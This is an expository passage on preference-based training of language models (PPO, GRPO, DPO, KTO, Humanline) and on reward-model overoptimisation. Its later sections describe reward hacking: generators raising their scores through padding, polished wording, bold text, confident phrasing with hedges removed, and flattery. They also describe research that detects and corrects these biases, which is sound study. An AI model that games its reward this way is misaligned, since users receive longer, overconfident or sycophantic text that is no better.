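Generating text is slow, so it is tempting to reuse each batch of responses for several updates. But the generator changes with each update, and the batch soon stops representing what it writes. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, reported that repeated updates on the same samples often led to "destructively large policy updates". Their method, PPO, tracks the ratio between a token's probability under the current generator and its probability under the version that wrote the batch. For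 each token, training maximises the smaller of two quantities:

ratio × advantage, and clip(ratio, 0.8, 1.2) × advantage

The clip function replaces anything below 0.8 with 0.8 and anything above 1.2 with 1.2. Suppose a token has an advantage of 1 and its ratio has reached 1.3. The smaller quantity is 1.2, and making the token more probable doesn't increase it, so the token stops influencing training. If the advantage is −1 at the same ratio, the smaller quantity is −1.3. Training then still lowers the token's probability, because the generator has moved in the wrong direction.

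Clipping and the KL penalty compare the generator with different earlier versions of itself. Clipping discourages large moves away from the version that wrote the current batch. The KL penalty limits the total distance from the reference model, which could otherwise grow very large over many small steps.

Schulman and colleagues tested clipping on seven simulated robot tasks, scaling the results so that a random policy scored 0 and the best result on each task scored 1. Training without clipping or a penalty averaged −0.39, and clipping at 0.8 and 1.2 averaged 0.82. The best version with a KL penalty on each update averaged 0.74.

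For text, PPO usually estimates the expected score with another network, the value model. Shao and colleagues point out that it is typically about as large as the generator, so it needs a lot of memory and computation. It is also hard to train because the reward model usually gives one score at the end of a response, but the value model has to predict that score at every token.

### GRPO and the group average

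Shao and colleagues removed the value model. In their method, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), the generator writes several responses to each prompt, and the mean score of those responses serves as the expected score. A response's advantage is its score minus the group mean, divided by the group's standard deviation.

Suppose the generator writes four budget summaries, and they score 0.2, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.8. The mean is 0.45 and the standard deviation is 0.218, so the advantages are about −1.15, −0.23, −0.23 and 1.61. Training makes the last summary more probable and the other three less probable. Some programs divide by three instead of four when computing the standard deviation, which gives advantages of about −0.99, −0.20, −0.20 and 1.39. *OR Else* (2026), a paper on an alternative to clipping, lists the choice of divisor, the group size and the diversity of the scores among the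 things that affect the estimate.

The two middling summaries fall below the mean only because the best summary raises it. If the best summary had scored 0.2 instead of 0.8, the mean would be 0.3, and a score of 0.4 would earn an advantage of +1. As Shao and colleagues note, this relative scoring suits a reward model trained on comparisons, because its scores are only meaningful relative to those of other responses to the same prompt. It also means that when all four summaries are bad, the highest-scoring one still gets a positive advantage.

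Dividing by the standard deviation also magnifies small differences between scores. Scores of 0.425, 0.445, 0.445 and 0.485 are ten times closer together than those in the first example, yet they give the same advantages. If the differences are mostly noise in the reward model, training treats that noise as a strong signal. Lambert describes a proposal to leave out the division, but this gives less weight to prompts on which the generator succeeds only occasionally, and those can be among the most useful.

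The original GRPO formula also introduces a distortion by averaging over the tokens in each response. A long bad response receives a smaller penalty per token than a short one, so a generator can reduce this penalty by writing more. *OR Else* cites a corrected version, Dr. GRPO, that addresses a bias towards longer responses.

Shao and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter generator this way, with 64 responses per question and a KL coefficient of 0.04. Its accuracy on MATH, a set of competition problems, rose from 46.8% to 51.7%. When the generator answered each question several times, its most common answer was correct more often than before training, but the chance that at least one answer was correct didn't improve. We would expect this from the formula for π*, since training shifts probability towards good answers the generator could already produce.

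*MDP-GRPO* (2026) includes the KL penalty in the baseline method for training a generator to follow instructions with several constraints, while *Implicit Hierarchical GRPO* (2026) omits it for mathematics problems whose answers a rule-based program checks. Omitting it is less risky with such a program, because there is no learned score whose errors the generator could exploit.

### Direct preference optimisation

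PPO for text involves up to four large models: the generator, the reference model, the reward model and the value model. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, showed how to manage with the first two. Their method, DPO, runs the formula for the best generator backwards. If the reward determines the best generator, then the best generator also reveals the reward. Taking logarithms of the formula for π* and rearranging gives:

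r(y) = β ln(π*(y) / π_ref(y)) + β ln Z

Z is still impossible to compute, but the Bradley–Terry model needs only the difference between two scores. Both responses answer the same prompt, so they share the same Z, and it cancels. The probability that a reviewer chooses one response over the other then depends only on quantities that the two models can compute. Substituting them into the loss from reward-model training gives:

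Loss = −ln σ( β ln(π(chosen) / π_ref(chosen)) − β ln(π(rejected) / π_ref(rejected)) )

Each response now has an implicit score, equal to β times the logarithm of the ratio of the generator's probability of writing it to the reference model's. Before training, the two models are identical, so every implicit score is zero and DPO predicts that reviewers are equally likely to prefer either response, as the reward model did at the start of the five-reviewer example. Training then corrects the prediction error in the same way, but it adjusts the generator's parameters, because the generator now also serves as the reviewer model.

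When three of five reviewers choose A, the best-fitting gap between implicit scores is again 0.405. If the reference model writes the drafts equally often, the trained generator writes A 60% of the time at β = 1 and 98% at β = 0.1. In this idealised case, DPO reaches the same result as fitting a reward model and then maximising the penalised objective, but generates no text during training.

Raheja and Pochhi point out that DPO enforces the KL constraint only at the optimal solution, whereas PPO's penalty applies throughout training. Unanimous labels are a particular problem because, as in reward-model training, no gap between the two drafts' scores fits them best. The loss keeps falling as the probability of the rejected draft approaches zero, whatever the value of β. When only one reviewer labels each pair, every pair looks unanimous. A variant called identity preference optimisation (IPO)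 addresses this by setting a fixed target for the gap and penalising the generator for exceeding it.

The loss also depends only on how likely the chosen draft is relative to the rejected one. Suppose training halves the chosen draft's probability and cuts the rejected draft's to an eighth of what it was. The ratio of the first to the second is now four times higher, so the loss has fallen, but the generator is less likely to write either draft. The lost probability goes to other texts, which may include some that no reviewer has seen.

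### Learning from text the generator didn't write

DPO is usually an offline method, meaning that it learns from a fixed collection of pairs, often written by other models. PPO and GRPO are online methods, which learn from what the generator currently writes. If no summary in the fixed collection contains an invented figure, DPO has no example that discourages inventing figures, even if the generator starts doing so halfway through training. An online method would at least have the reward model score the summaries with invented figures.

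Raheja and Pochhi describe a theorem by Song and colleagues that makes this precise. To guarantee reaching the best generator, offline comparison methods need data that cover the responses of every generator that training might produce, while online methods need data that cover only the best one's responses. But an online method still depends on the reward model's ability to score unfamiliar text accurately. If the reward model gives high scores to confident-sounding figures, having it score more invented ones makes the problem worse.

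Shao and colleagues compared the two kinds of data in their mathematics experiments. Early in training, rejection sampling on fresh answers did about as well as rejection sampling on the original model's answers. It did clearly better later, once the generator differed more from the original model.

Liu, Muennighoff and Ethayarajh (2025) tested open-ended text more directly in *Humanline*. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model to follow instructions with DPO, GRPO and a third method, KTO. Each method had an online and an offline version that used the same prompts, reward model and number of examples. With GPT-4.1 as the judge, the online versions' win rates against a strong model were 1.3 to 1.6 times those of the offline versions. DPO gained from fresh text too, so much of its weakness lies in the data people usually give it and not in the loss. However, online GRPO took more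 than twelve times as long as offline GRPO.

### KTO and prospect theory

DPO still needs pairs of responses, but most everyday feedback doesn't come in pairs. A user who clicks thumbs-down on a budget summary hasn't compared it with another one. *KTO* (Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues, 2024) introduced a method that needs only a label of "good" or "bad" for each response. The method is based on prospect theory, Kahneman and Tversky's account of how people choose between gambles.

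In prospect theory, people judge an outcome as a gain or a loss relative to a reference point. A gain of z dollars has a subjective value of z^α, and a loss of z dollars has a value of −λz^α. Tversky and Kahneman's experiments gave median values of 0.88 for α and 2.25 for λ. An α below 1 means that each extra dollar matters less than the one before. Losses matter more than equal gains when λ is above 1, which is called loss aversion. A gamble with an 80% chance of winning $100 and a 20% chance of losing $100 has an average payoff of $60, but with the median values it is worth about as much as a certain $30.

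KTO replaces dollars with s, the logarithm of how much more likely the generator is to write a response than the reference model was. The reference point z₀ is the KL divergence between the two models, which is the average of s over the generator's own output. The value of a response is then:

- λ_D × σ(β(s − z₀)) for a response labelled good
- λ_U × σ(β(z₀ − s)) for a response labelled bad

Training maximises the average value. Ethayarajh and colleagues replaced the power function with the sigmoid σ because the power function made training numerically unstable. They also replaced λ with two weights, λ_D for good responses and λ_U for bad ones.

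The reference point stops the generator from improving its result just by shifting towards some general style. Such a shift may make a good summary more likely, but it also raises the divergence, so the summary gains little relative to z₀. To do better, the generator has to learn what distinguishes the good responses. Computing z₀ exactly would require generating new text, so KTO estimates it by pairing prompts with responses to other prompts, which is quick but biased.

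Even with such simple labels, KTO matched or beat DPO on models of 1 to 30 billion parameters when Ethayarajh and colleagues split each preference pair into one good and one bad example. On another dataset, they kept only one response per prompt, which cut the training data by 72%. GPT-4 preferred the KTO-trained generator's responses to those in the dataset 63.1% of the time, compared with 60.0% for a generator trained with DPO on the full data. The uncertainty was nearly four points either way, so this shows that KTO did about as well as DPO with much less data, but not that it was better.

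Part of the explanation may be that KTO largely ignores examples whose s is very far from z₀. If a reviewer labels a terrible summary "good" by mistake, the generator will remain unlikely to write it, and the example will soon have little influence. An unusual but correct example can lose its influence in the same way. Ethayarajh and colleagues also proved that when reviewers disagree, DPO's best generator can favour the minority's preferred draft, as in the last column of the earlier table. KTO with equal weights increases the relative likelihood of the majority's choice.

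Single "good" or "bad" labels bring back a problem that comparisons were supposed to avoid. Each label depends on the reviewer's strictness as well as the quality of the text, so a strict reviewer may call a summary bad when a lenient one would call it good.

### Humanline and perceived probability

Ethayarajh and colleagues also proved that DPO and PPO's clipped loss belong to a family of loss functions they call "human-aware losses", which treat feedback as gains and losses relative to a reference point. Liu and colleagues argue that DPO, KTO, PPO and GRPO all contain a model of human utility based on prospect theory, and that this helps explain why online training works better than offline training.

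Their argument relies on a second part of prospect theory, which is that people misjudge probabilities, giving too much weight to extreme outcomes and too little to ordinary ones. Liu and colleagues give the example of a person who treats a 20% chance of winning $100 as if it were 30%, and a 60% chance of winning $50 as if it were 50%. If people perceive a generator's possible responses this way, training on a sample that matches their perception should serve them best. The generator's own current output comes closer to such a sample than old text from another model does.

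Liu and colleagues then derived a rule that discards tokens to imitate the distorted probabilities, and proved that the clipped part of PPO and GRPO is a limiting case of this rule. On this account, Schulman and colleagues built a human perceptual bias into PPO while trying to stabilise it.

The theory led to two changes to existing methods. The first regularly replaces the reference model with a recent version of the generator. The second clips each token's probability ratio to between 0.22 and 4.48 before it enters the loss. With both changes, offline versions of DPO, KTO and GRPO followed instructions about as well as the online versions. Offline GRPO with the changes trained more than six times faster than online GRPO. The offline text had to be reasonably likely under the starting model, and training on the least likely quarter of it gave significantly worse results.

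### Whether the losses reveal anything about reviewers

These methods work, though possibly for reasons unrelated to how reviewers think. Some evidence favours the psychological account. Ethayarajh and colleagues found that two human-aware losses did at least as well as two methods outside that family at every model size, although the difference was significant only from 13 billion parameters up. Making KTO's value function a straight line, so that gains and losses never level off, cut accuracy on a set of hard reasoning problems from 52.6% to 6.1%. KTO's lead over DPO was also larger when people judged the results than when a language model did.

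The proof that a loss is "human-aware," however, shows less than the name suggests. The definition requires a reference point and a value function that never decreases, but not loss aversion or gains that level off. Many sensible training losses would reward doing better than a baseline, whoever was judging. The loss also treats a change in a text's probability as the gain, and a reviewer never sees that change. It matches the reviewer's reward, up to a constant for each prompt, only if training reaches the optimum.

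Matching human loss aversion more closely mostly made results worse, which seems to count against the idea that the losses work because they resemble human judgement. Ethayarajh and colleagues recommend giving good examples between 1 and 1.5 times the total weight of bad ones. When they gave bad examples twice the weight of good ones, close to the human figure of 2.25, accuracy fell from 52.6% to 30.5% on the reasoning problems and from 53.5% to 47.0% on school mathematics, though results on a programming test improved slightly. They suggest that heavier weights on bad examples might suit tasks such as avoiding toxic text. If so, the right weight depends on the task, and we can learn little from it about the reviewer's attitude to losses. These results are an imperfect test of loss aversion, because KTO attaches its weights to the labels, and a response labelled good can still fall below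 the reference point during training.

The benefits also appear without human reviewers. Clipping improved the control of simulated robots in 2017, when no person was judging their movements. Liu and colleagues' modified GRPO learned mathematics from automatically checked answers and matched ordinary online GRPO at 59.3% accuracy, while collecting fresh text 64 times less often. An engineering explanation covers both cases. *Clipping-Free Policy Optimization for Large Language Models* (2026) describes clipping as an approximation of a trust region, a limit on how far one update can move the generator. Liu and colleagues suggest that human perception may still matter in mathematics because mathematical reasoning is written in language, but this can't explain the robot results. The levelling-off in KTO also has an engineering explanation, since a loss that ignores extreme examples is less vulnerable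 to wrong labels whether or not people value text that way.

Most of the improvement in *Humanline* came from updating the reference model, but clipping was needed to close the remaining gap. Liu and colleagues justify the updates by saying that people's standards shift as the generator improves, but the updates also keep the comparison close to what the generator currently writes. They chose the clipping range because it worked well in training, and didn't derive it from measurements of human perception.

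The researchers are cautious about whether prospect theory describes how people judge text. Ethayarajh and colleagues write that a value function for monetary gambles is "almost certainly different" from how people perceive the quality of text. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that they assume the theory applies to generated text, because measuring perceived probabilities over so many possible responses is intractable. Prospect theory has led to useful training methods, but their success is weak evidence that reviewers judge text as the theory describes.

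To get better evidence, researchers would have to start by measuring how strongly reviewers react to summaries that are better or worse than they expected, and fit a value function to those reactions. They could then train one generator with the fitted function and others with functions that are equally stable but have the wrong shape for those reviewers. If the psychological account is right, the same reviewers should prefer the first generator's summaries, and reviewers who react differently should need a different loss.

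## What happens when the score is pushed too far

All the training methods described so far assume that better text gets a higher score. This is mostly true at first, but with further training the score often keeps rising while the quality reviewers see levels off and then falls. Researchers call this overoptimisation and often cite Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

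### Why high scores attract errors

Suppose the reward model's score for a summary is its true quality plus a random error. The top-scoring summary out of a hundred is probably good, but its error is probably also in its favour, since a lucky error helps a summary come top. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, show that when quality and error are independent and normally distributed, the expected gain in quality is the gain in score multiplied by:

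Var(quality) / (Var(quality) + Var(error))

If the score's errors have half the variance of true quality, summaries that score 3 points above average are only 2 points better on average. Average quality still rises with the score, so this kind of noise can't explain a fall in quality.

Quality falls when the reward model's errors get worse as training goes on. Developers fit the reward model to a limited set of texts. Suppose these were budget summaries of two to six sentences, and reviewers preferred the longer ones because they more often included the cost. The reward model may learn that longer is better, which is a reasonable rule for summaries of that length. Training then makes long summaries more probable, and soon the generator writes twenty sentences, a length no reviewer saw. The reward model still adds points for each sentence, long after a reader would have lost patience. Training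 finds such errors efficiently because it favors whatever scores highest, whether the text is excellent or is bad and has an inflated score.

### The curves of 2022

Measuring the fall with human reviewers would take an enormous number of labels, so Gao and colleagues replaced the reviewers with a "gold" reward model of 6 billion parameters. It labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, always choosing the response it scored higher. The researchers trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on up to 90,000 of these labels. They then optimised a generator against each smaller model and scored the results with the gold model.

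They tried both best-of-n selection and reinforcement learning with PPO. Let d be the square root of the KL divergence from the starting generator, whose average gold score they set to zero. The gold score then followed two formulas:

- Best-of-n: R(d) = d(α − βd)
- Reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β ln d)

Here α describes how quickly quality improves early on, and β how quickly the improvement wears off. This β is unrelated to the KL coefficient. The small model's own score rises faster than α. Gao and colleagues attribute that difference to ordinary noise, and β mostly to the reward model's failures on unfamiliar text.

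For best-of-n, quality peaks at d = α/(2β) and falls back to its starting level at twice that distance. Choosing the best of n responses produces a divergence of ln n − (n − 1)/n. If α = 1 and β = 0.25, for example, quality peaks at about n = 150, where the chosen response is one standard deviation better than average. At n = 24 million, it is no better than a response picked at random. Reinforcement learning produces much more divergence for the same gain, so the two methods can't be compared by divergence alone.

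The best-of-n formula also correctly predicted results up to n = 60,000, although the researchers had chosen it using only results up to n = 1,000.

Larger reward models did better. In reinforcement learning, α hardly changed with the reward model's size, while β decreased smoothly as the model grew. More comparisons also helped, although reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 barely beat guessing. Using four times as many comparisons improved the results, but training four times on the same comparisons did not.

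The experiment measures how far the small models depart from the gold model. Real overoptimisation also includes the gap between the gold model's labels and what people want, which the experiment leaves out.

### What later studies confirm and revise

The rise and fall also occurs without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the reinforcement-learning formula fits the win rates of generators trained with methods such as DPO, though a quadratic in d fits about as well. According to the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), overoptimisation can begin before the first pass through the training data is complete.

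Gao and colleagues found no clean rule for how the amount of preference data affects the curves. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) proposes one. The experiments used a 70-billion-parameter gold model, reward models of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. The highest gold score they could reach grew with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. That square root rises only from 2.5 to 3.6 as the data increases 500-fold.

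One theory treats optimisation as picking the best of many random draws. The best of m draws from a normal distribution lies about √(2 ln m) standard deviations above the mean, but a limited set of comparisons can rank only a limited number of draws, and searching through more gains nothing. The allowed KL divergence should therefore grow with the logarithm of the number of comparisons, and a developer with little data should stop optimising sooner.

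The slow growth is better established than its exact form. For the smallest reward model, the square root of the logarithm explained 99.2% of the variation and the plain logarithm 99.0%, while a straight line explained 57%. Aouad and colleagues tested the rule on best-of-n and on an idealised reweighting of existing responses, but have not yet tested it with human preferences or by training a generator.

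The generator's size may also affect when its gold score peaks. Gao and colleagues found that generators of 1.2 and 6 billion parameters peaked at almost the same divergence. Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, trained generators to write stories. Their reward models were language models that compared two stories, and their gold model was a 32-billion-parameter model fitted to Reddit votes. With a 4-billion-parameter reward model that reasoned before giving its verdict, the 8-billion-parameter generator peaked around step 130 and the 4-billion-parameter one around step 320. Two smaller generators peaked near the end of the run, at about step 460. These are training steps, not divergences, so the two studies don't directly conflict. But a developer who switches to a larger generator shouldn't assume that the old stopping point is still safe.

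### Features that generators exploit

Reward models pick up surface features partly because these features help predict reviewers' choices. Oprea and Bâra (2026), in *Preference learning in shades of gray*, gave ten language models four extra measurements of each response: its length, its toxicity, its similarity to the prompt and whether it was a refusal. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the models' predictions improved from below 0.74 to as much as 0.84. The score becomes unreliable when a generator can produce such a feature without the quality that usually accompanies it.

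Length is the best-known case, and reward models can be biased either for or against longer answers. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, tested five reward models on school mathematics problems. Each problem had a wrong answer, a correct answer of similar length and a padded version of the correct answer, which averaged 477 words instead of 171. An older model did no better than chance when the two answers were similar in length, but usually chose the correct answer when it was padded. Several newer models were more likely to rank a wrong answer above a correct one if the correct one was padded. Their developers had curated the training data to remove the preference for length, and seem to have overcorrected.

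A small share of bad labels can give a reward model a strong formatting bias. In *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* (2025), researchers falsely marked bold text as better than identical plain text in 0.7% of the training pairs, and did something similar with lists in 1.4%. The reward model then favoured bold text 89.0% of the time and lists 92.5%. A likely reason is that when the words are identical, only the formatting can explain the label, and these labels always favoured the formatted version.

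A confident tone raises scores too. Fein and colleagues put "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is" in front of correct answers, and the reward models' accuracy dropped by an average of 22.6%. All five models also scored a wrong answer higher without a hedge than with one, which rewards a generator for leaving out expressions of uncertainty.

Flattery is harder to remove. *RewardExplainer* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested three reward models on a benchmark of reward exploitation, and they scored between 69% and 80% on its sycophancy cases. Further training on ordinary preference data lowered all three scores by 2 to 5 points, perhaps because reviewers sometimes reward flattery.

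### A 7B and a 72B reward model

In *Nemotron-Cascade*, Wang, Lee and colleagues (2025) trained the same 7-billion-parameter generator with reward models of 7 to 72 billion parameters. With the 7B reward model, the score tended to rise because responses got longer. With the 72B model, response lengths were much more stable.

The researchers tested the generators on ArenaHard, a benchmark of difficult requests, with and without an adjustment for style. The adjustment made a large difference to the score of the generator trained with the 7B reward model, which suggests that much of its apparent improvement came from style. The generator trained with the 72B reward model had the best adjusted score, and its accuracy on a mathematics competition was about 3% higher than that of the generator trained with the 7B model.

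Training with the 7B reward model also tended to collapse. Wang and colleagues delayed the collapse by averaging the loss within each response first, which restrained length, and by squeezing the rewards to between −1 and 1. Together, these changes extended stable training from 350 steps to 950 and raised the ordinary ArenaHard score from 46.6 to 50.8. But the style-adjusted score was 46.6 with the first change alone, at step 550, and 45.8 with both, so the later gain probably came mostly from style. With the 72B reward model and a different generator, training was stable without either change, and without a KL penalty.

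### Finding shortcuts by editing the text

The simplest way to look for shortcuts is to count features of the text and compare the counts with the scores. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026), for example, counts characters and paragraph breaks. But a longer response may score higher because it contains more useful information, so editing one feature while leaving the rest of the text alone gives better evidence.

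He and colleagues automate this. Their explainer, a language model, reads a high-scoring and a low-scoring response to the same prompt and proposes features that might explain the gap. A second language model adds each feature to the low-scoring response and removes it from the high-scoring one, changing as little else as possible. The reward model then scores both edited texts. A feature passes if adding it raises the score and removing it lowers the score. The researchers use the results to train the explainer to propose better features.

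| Question | Edit | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Why can cattle fly? | Add a direct "no" at the start | 0.30 | 3.03 |
| Why can cattle fly? | Remove the direct answer from the start of a better response | 7.06 | 5.75 |
| Why are waves always on land? | Add a question about which kind of wave the user means | −4.16 | −1.69 |
| Why are waves always on land? | Remove a similar invitation from a better response | 4.63 | 4.31 |

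Rewarding a direct answer makes sense, but the first edited response's score rose by 2.7 points even though it still included the false claim that cattle have "wings or the ability to fly".

For one reward model, He and colleagues identified six suspicious features:

- padding
- polished wording
- repeating the user's details
- straying into related topics
- assertive phrasing
- precise-looking statements of uncertainty

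In one example of polished wording, "You can expect around 70% accuracy" becomes "You may anticipate an accuracy level of approximately 70%", which adds no information.

The proposals are often wrong. In one test, 48% of the trained explainer's proposals passed in both directions, compared with 36% for GPT-4o. An edit can also change more than intended. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) includes instructions for making a response vaguer and then rewriting the vague version to be precise at about the same length, which helps separate vagueness from length. The method only identifies what changes the score, so a person still has to decide whether those features should affect it.

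He and colleagues also used the six features to repair reward models. They added the features to responses that reviewers had rejected, then trained the reward model to keep ranking those responses lower. One model's score on the reward-exploitation benchmark rose from 70.2% to 78.7%. The same amount of ordinary preference data raised it to 76.2%, so most of the gain came from more data. On a second benchmark of biases, the targeted examples raised the score from 69.0% to 74.5%, while ordinary data raised it only to 70.1%.

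### KL penalties and early stopping

A KL penalty keeps the generator close to text that the reward model can score reliably. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, the gold score at a given divergence was the same with or without the penalty, so the penalty worked only as early stopping. They caution that this result may depend on their settings.

A penalty can also be too strong. When Raychev and colleagues lowered the KL coefficient from 0.1 to 0.002, the generator's peak gold rating rose from 357 to 1,122 Elo points. Elo is a rating scale from chess, on which a 100-point lead normally means winning about 64% of comparisons.

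Divergence from the reference model measures how much the text has changed, not whether it has improved. Suppose the reference model opens one reply in twenty with a compliment. If the trained model opens every reply with one, that adds ln 20, or about 3, to the divergence, as much as choosing the best of 54 responses would add.

Early stopping means keeping a version of the generator from before quality declines. It requires an independent measure of quality, because the reward model's score may still be rising when quality starts to fall. In one of Raychev and colleagues' runs with a specially trained reward model, the gold rating peaked at 803 and fell to 501 by step 460. By then, a generator trained with an off-the-shelf reward model of the same size had reached 542, so the specially trained model was the better choice only for a developer who stopped in time.

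Even the best version may have flaws. In another setup, 94% of the stories from the highest-rated version began with the same line. A judge that compares two stories at a time can't detect that nearly all the others start the same way.

### Length penalties and bias substitution

One remedy for long responses is to deduct points for length. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) trained a 3-billion-parameter generator with deductions of 0, 4 or 8 points per hundred tokens. The deductions shortened the responses, but the generator also became overconfident and answered fewer open-ended factual questions correctly. Neither problem appeared without the deduction. When length no longer raises the score, training shifts to other features that still do, which Lamparth and colleagues call reward bias substitution.

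Tests on a fixed set of responses can fail to show whether a correction to the reward has worked. Lamparth and colleagues proved that a correction that removes a bias, one that replaces it with another bias, and one that goes too far can all produce identical results on such a set, even if the tester knows the true quality of every response. To tell them apart, developers have to examine what the generator writes after training with the corrected reward, and track several features at once. None of the 30 published fixes that the researchers surveyed came with the necessary evidence.

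Other corrections are more precise. *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) fits a curve to the relationship between length and reward, instead of assuming that every extra word has the same effect. Fein and colleagues find the direction in the reward model's internal representation that separates padded answers from concise ones, and subtract it. This reduced the biases towards length and confidence, but worked less well on sycophancy. For DPO and similar methods, the 2024 study of direct alignment algorithms found that a length correction didn't prevent overoptimisation and might have made it worse.

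### Ensembles and larger reward models

An ensemble is a group of reward models that score the same response. Developers can average the scores, take the lowest, or treat disagreement as a warning that the text is unfamiliar. Ensembles help when the models make different mistakes. They "mitigate but do not eliminate reward hacking", according to the title of a study by Eisenstein and colleagues that Aouad and colleagues cite. Oprea and Bâra's review reaches a similar conclusion.

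The five reward models that Fein and colleagues measured erred in different directions on length, so averaging their scores might cancel some of that bias. But all five preferred confident wrong answers to hedged ones, and so would their average. Models trained on similar data are likely to share such errors. An ensemble also multiplies the computation needed for scoring. Developers can avoid this by merging several reward models into one, an approach that *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) lists among current remedies.

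The evidence for larger reward models is stronger. It includes Gao and colleagues' curves, the Nemotron-Cascade comparison and Raychev and colleagues' story-writing experiments. In the story-writing experiments, a 4-billion-parameter generator reached a peak rating of 1,719 with a 14-billion-parameter reward model and 1,488 with a 4-billion one, when neither reward model reasoned before giving its verdict. Among reward models that did reason first, the 8-billion model slightly outperformed the 14-billion one.

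Making a reward model larger or more accurate on a fixed test doesn't fully prevent over-optimization. The reasoning reward models agreed with the gold model's labels more often, yet the generators trained on them were rated lower in seven of eight matched comparisons. That result depends on the gold model, and a small check with a different judge was inconclusive.

### Fresh labels on current output

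Collecting new labels addresses the cause more directly, because reviewers judge the unfamiliar texts that the generator now writes. Gao and colleagues estimated the benefit from their reinforcement-learning curve. Suppose training covers a total distance d in k equal rounds, with a new reward model for each. If α and β stay the same and the distances add up, each round gains (d/k)(α − β ln(d/k)). The total is:

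d(α − β ln d + β ln k)

Training in k rounds gains βd ln k more than training in a single round. Going from two rounds to four adds as much as going from one to two, so each extra round adds less. The α term doesn't change, so the loss from ordinary noise remains. This result is calculated rather than measured, and Gao and colleagues expect it to fail when the rounds become very short. Direct evidence from Ziegler and colleagues shows a clear benefit for summaries but not for style tasks.

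New labels are also expensive, and they help only when reviewers notice what is wrong.

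## Learning from written critiques and rubrics

When a reviewer picks draft B over draft A, the label doesn't record her reason. She may have chosen B because it stated the cost, because it was longer, or because it sounded more confident. A reward model trained on such labels can therefore learn to score longer drafts higher, even when she cared only about the cost.

A one-sentence comment from the reviewer, such as "A leaves out the cost", would remove the ambiguity. Developers can use such comments to train a reward model that writes out its reasons, or they can turn the reviewer's expectations into a list of checks.

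### Reward models that write out their reasons

An ordinary reward model converts a text straight into a number. A generative reward model is a language model that writes an assessment first:

1. It receives the prompt and one or two responses, sometimes with criteria.
2. It writes a critique, for example "Draft A omits the cost, which is the main point of the report."
3. It ends with a verdict in a fixed format, either a score or the letter of the better response.
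4. A program reads the verdict and turns it into a reward. A score can serve as it stands, but A-or-B verdicts first have to be combined into a ranking.

Developers can prompt an existing model to assess a pair of texts with a critique and a verdict, or train one by reinforcement learning on pairs that people have compared. In training, the model writes several assessments of each pair. An assessment receives a reward of 1 if its verdict matches the reviewer's choice and 0 if it doesn't, and GRPO makes the rewarded assessments more probable. Because GRPO reinforces the whole assessment, it also reinforces a wrong critique when the verdict matches.

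Writing a critique seems to make a model's scores more accurate. In *IRPM*, Song, Xie and colleagues (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter model with and without critiques. It averaged 74.0% accuracy on two benchmarks with critiques and 71.6% when it gave only a score.

### Comparing two texts or scoring one

Generative reward models can be pairwise, reading two responses together like the preference models described earlier, or pointwise, scoring each response alone. Reading two responses together helps a model notice small differences, but it again takes more computation. For eight responses to one prompt, the pointwise model of Song and colleagues needs eight assessments. One pairwise method they used for comparison needed 32, because it matched each response against four others.

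A tournament needs fewer comparisons. In a double-elimination tournament, a response drops out after two losses, and the final ranks become evenly spaced rewards from 1 for the best to 0 for the worst. These rewards don't show whether the winner was much better or barely better than the runner-up.

Pointwise models are difficult to train on most human data because it consists of comparisons. Song and colleagues have the model write four scored critiques of the chosen response and four of the rejected one, showing it only one response at a time. A critique of the chosen response earns a reward if its score beats the rejected response's average by a set margin. The opposite rule applies to critiques of the rejected response. The researchers also tried using the Bradley–Terry probability as the reward, but training collapsed because the model could always earn more by pushing the scores further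 apart.

They then trained three 32-billion-parameter models on the same 21,000 comparisons. The pointwise model averaged 77.1% on the two benchmarks, the pairwise model 77.7%, and an ordinary Bradley–Terry reward model 71.6%. The pairwise model did better on the benchmark that tests sensitivity to subtle changes, and the pointwise model did better on the one with harder reasoning problems. The pointwise model gave both responses the same score in 8.2% of cases. Averaging eight scores per response almost eliminated these ties and raised accuracy across four benchmarks from 77.2% to 81.4%, but took eight times as much computation.

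### Right verdicts with wrong reasons

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* that a correct verdict is weak evidence of a sound critique, because a model that guesses between two responses will be right half the time. In one example, a model compares two accounts of the French Revolution, calls both factually correct, and prefers the first for its structure. The human reviewer also chose the first, but because the second contained historical errors.

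The researchers measured how often a correct verdict came with a flawed critique, using HelpSteer3, a public dataset in which reviewers explain their preferences in writing. The share was 26% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 34% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 44% for a specialised 7-billion-parameter reward model. Gemini 2.5 Pro also checked the critiques, so its own figure may be too low.

Training on critiques requires an automatic way to tell sound critiques from flawed ones. The researchers labelled 49 model-written critiques by hand and tested whether language models could reproduce the labels. In the first test, the models used only the critique. In the second, they compared its main arguments with those in the reviewer's own critique.

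| Checking model | Correct without the reviewer's critique | Correct with it |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 36 of 49 | 45 of 49 |
| GPT-5 mini | 24 of 49 | 42 of 49 |
| GPT-4o mini | 13 of 49 | 36 of 49 |

The sample is small, but the differences are large. Wang and colleagues chose GPT-5 mini for its lower cost and had it compute an F1 score, which is 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall). Precision is the share of the model's main arguments that match the reviewer's, and recall is the share of the reviewer's arguments that the model found.

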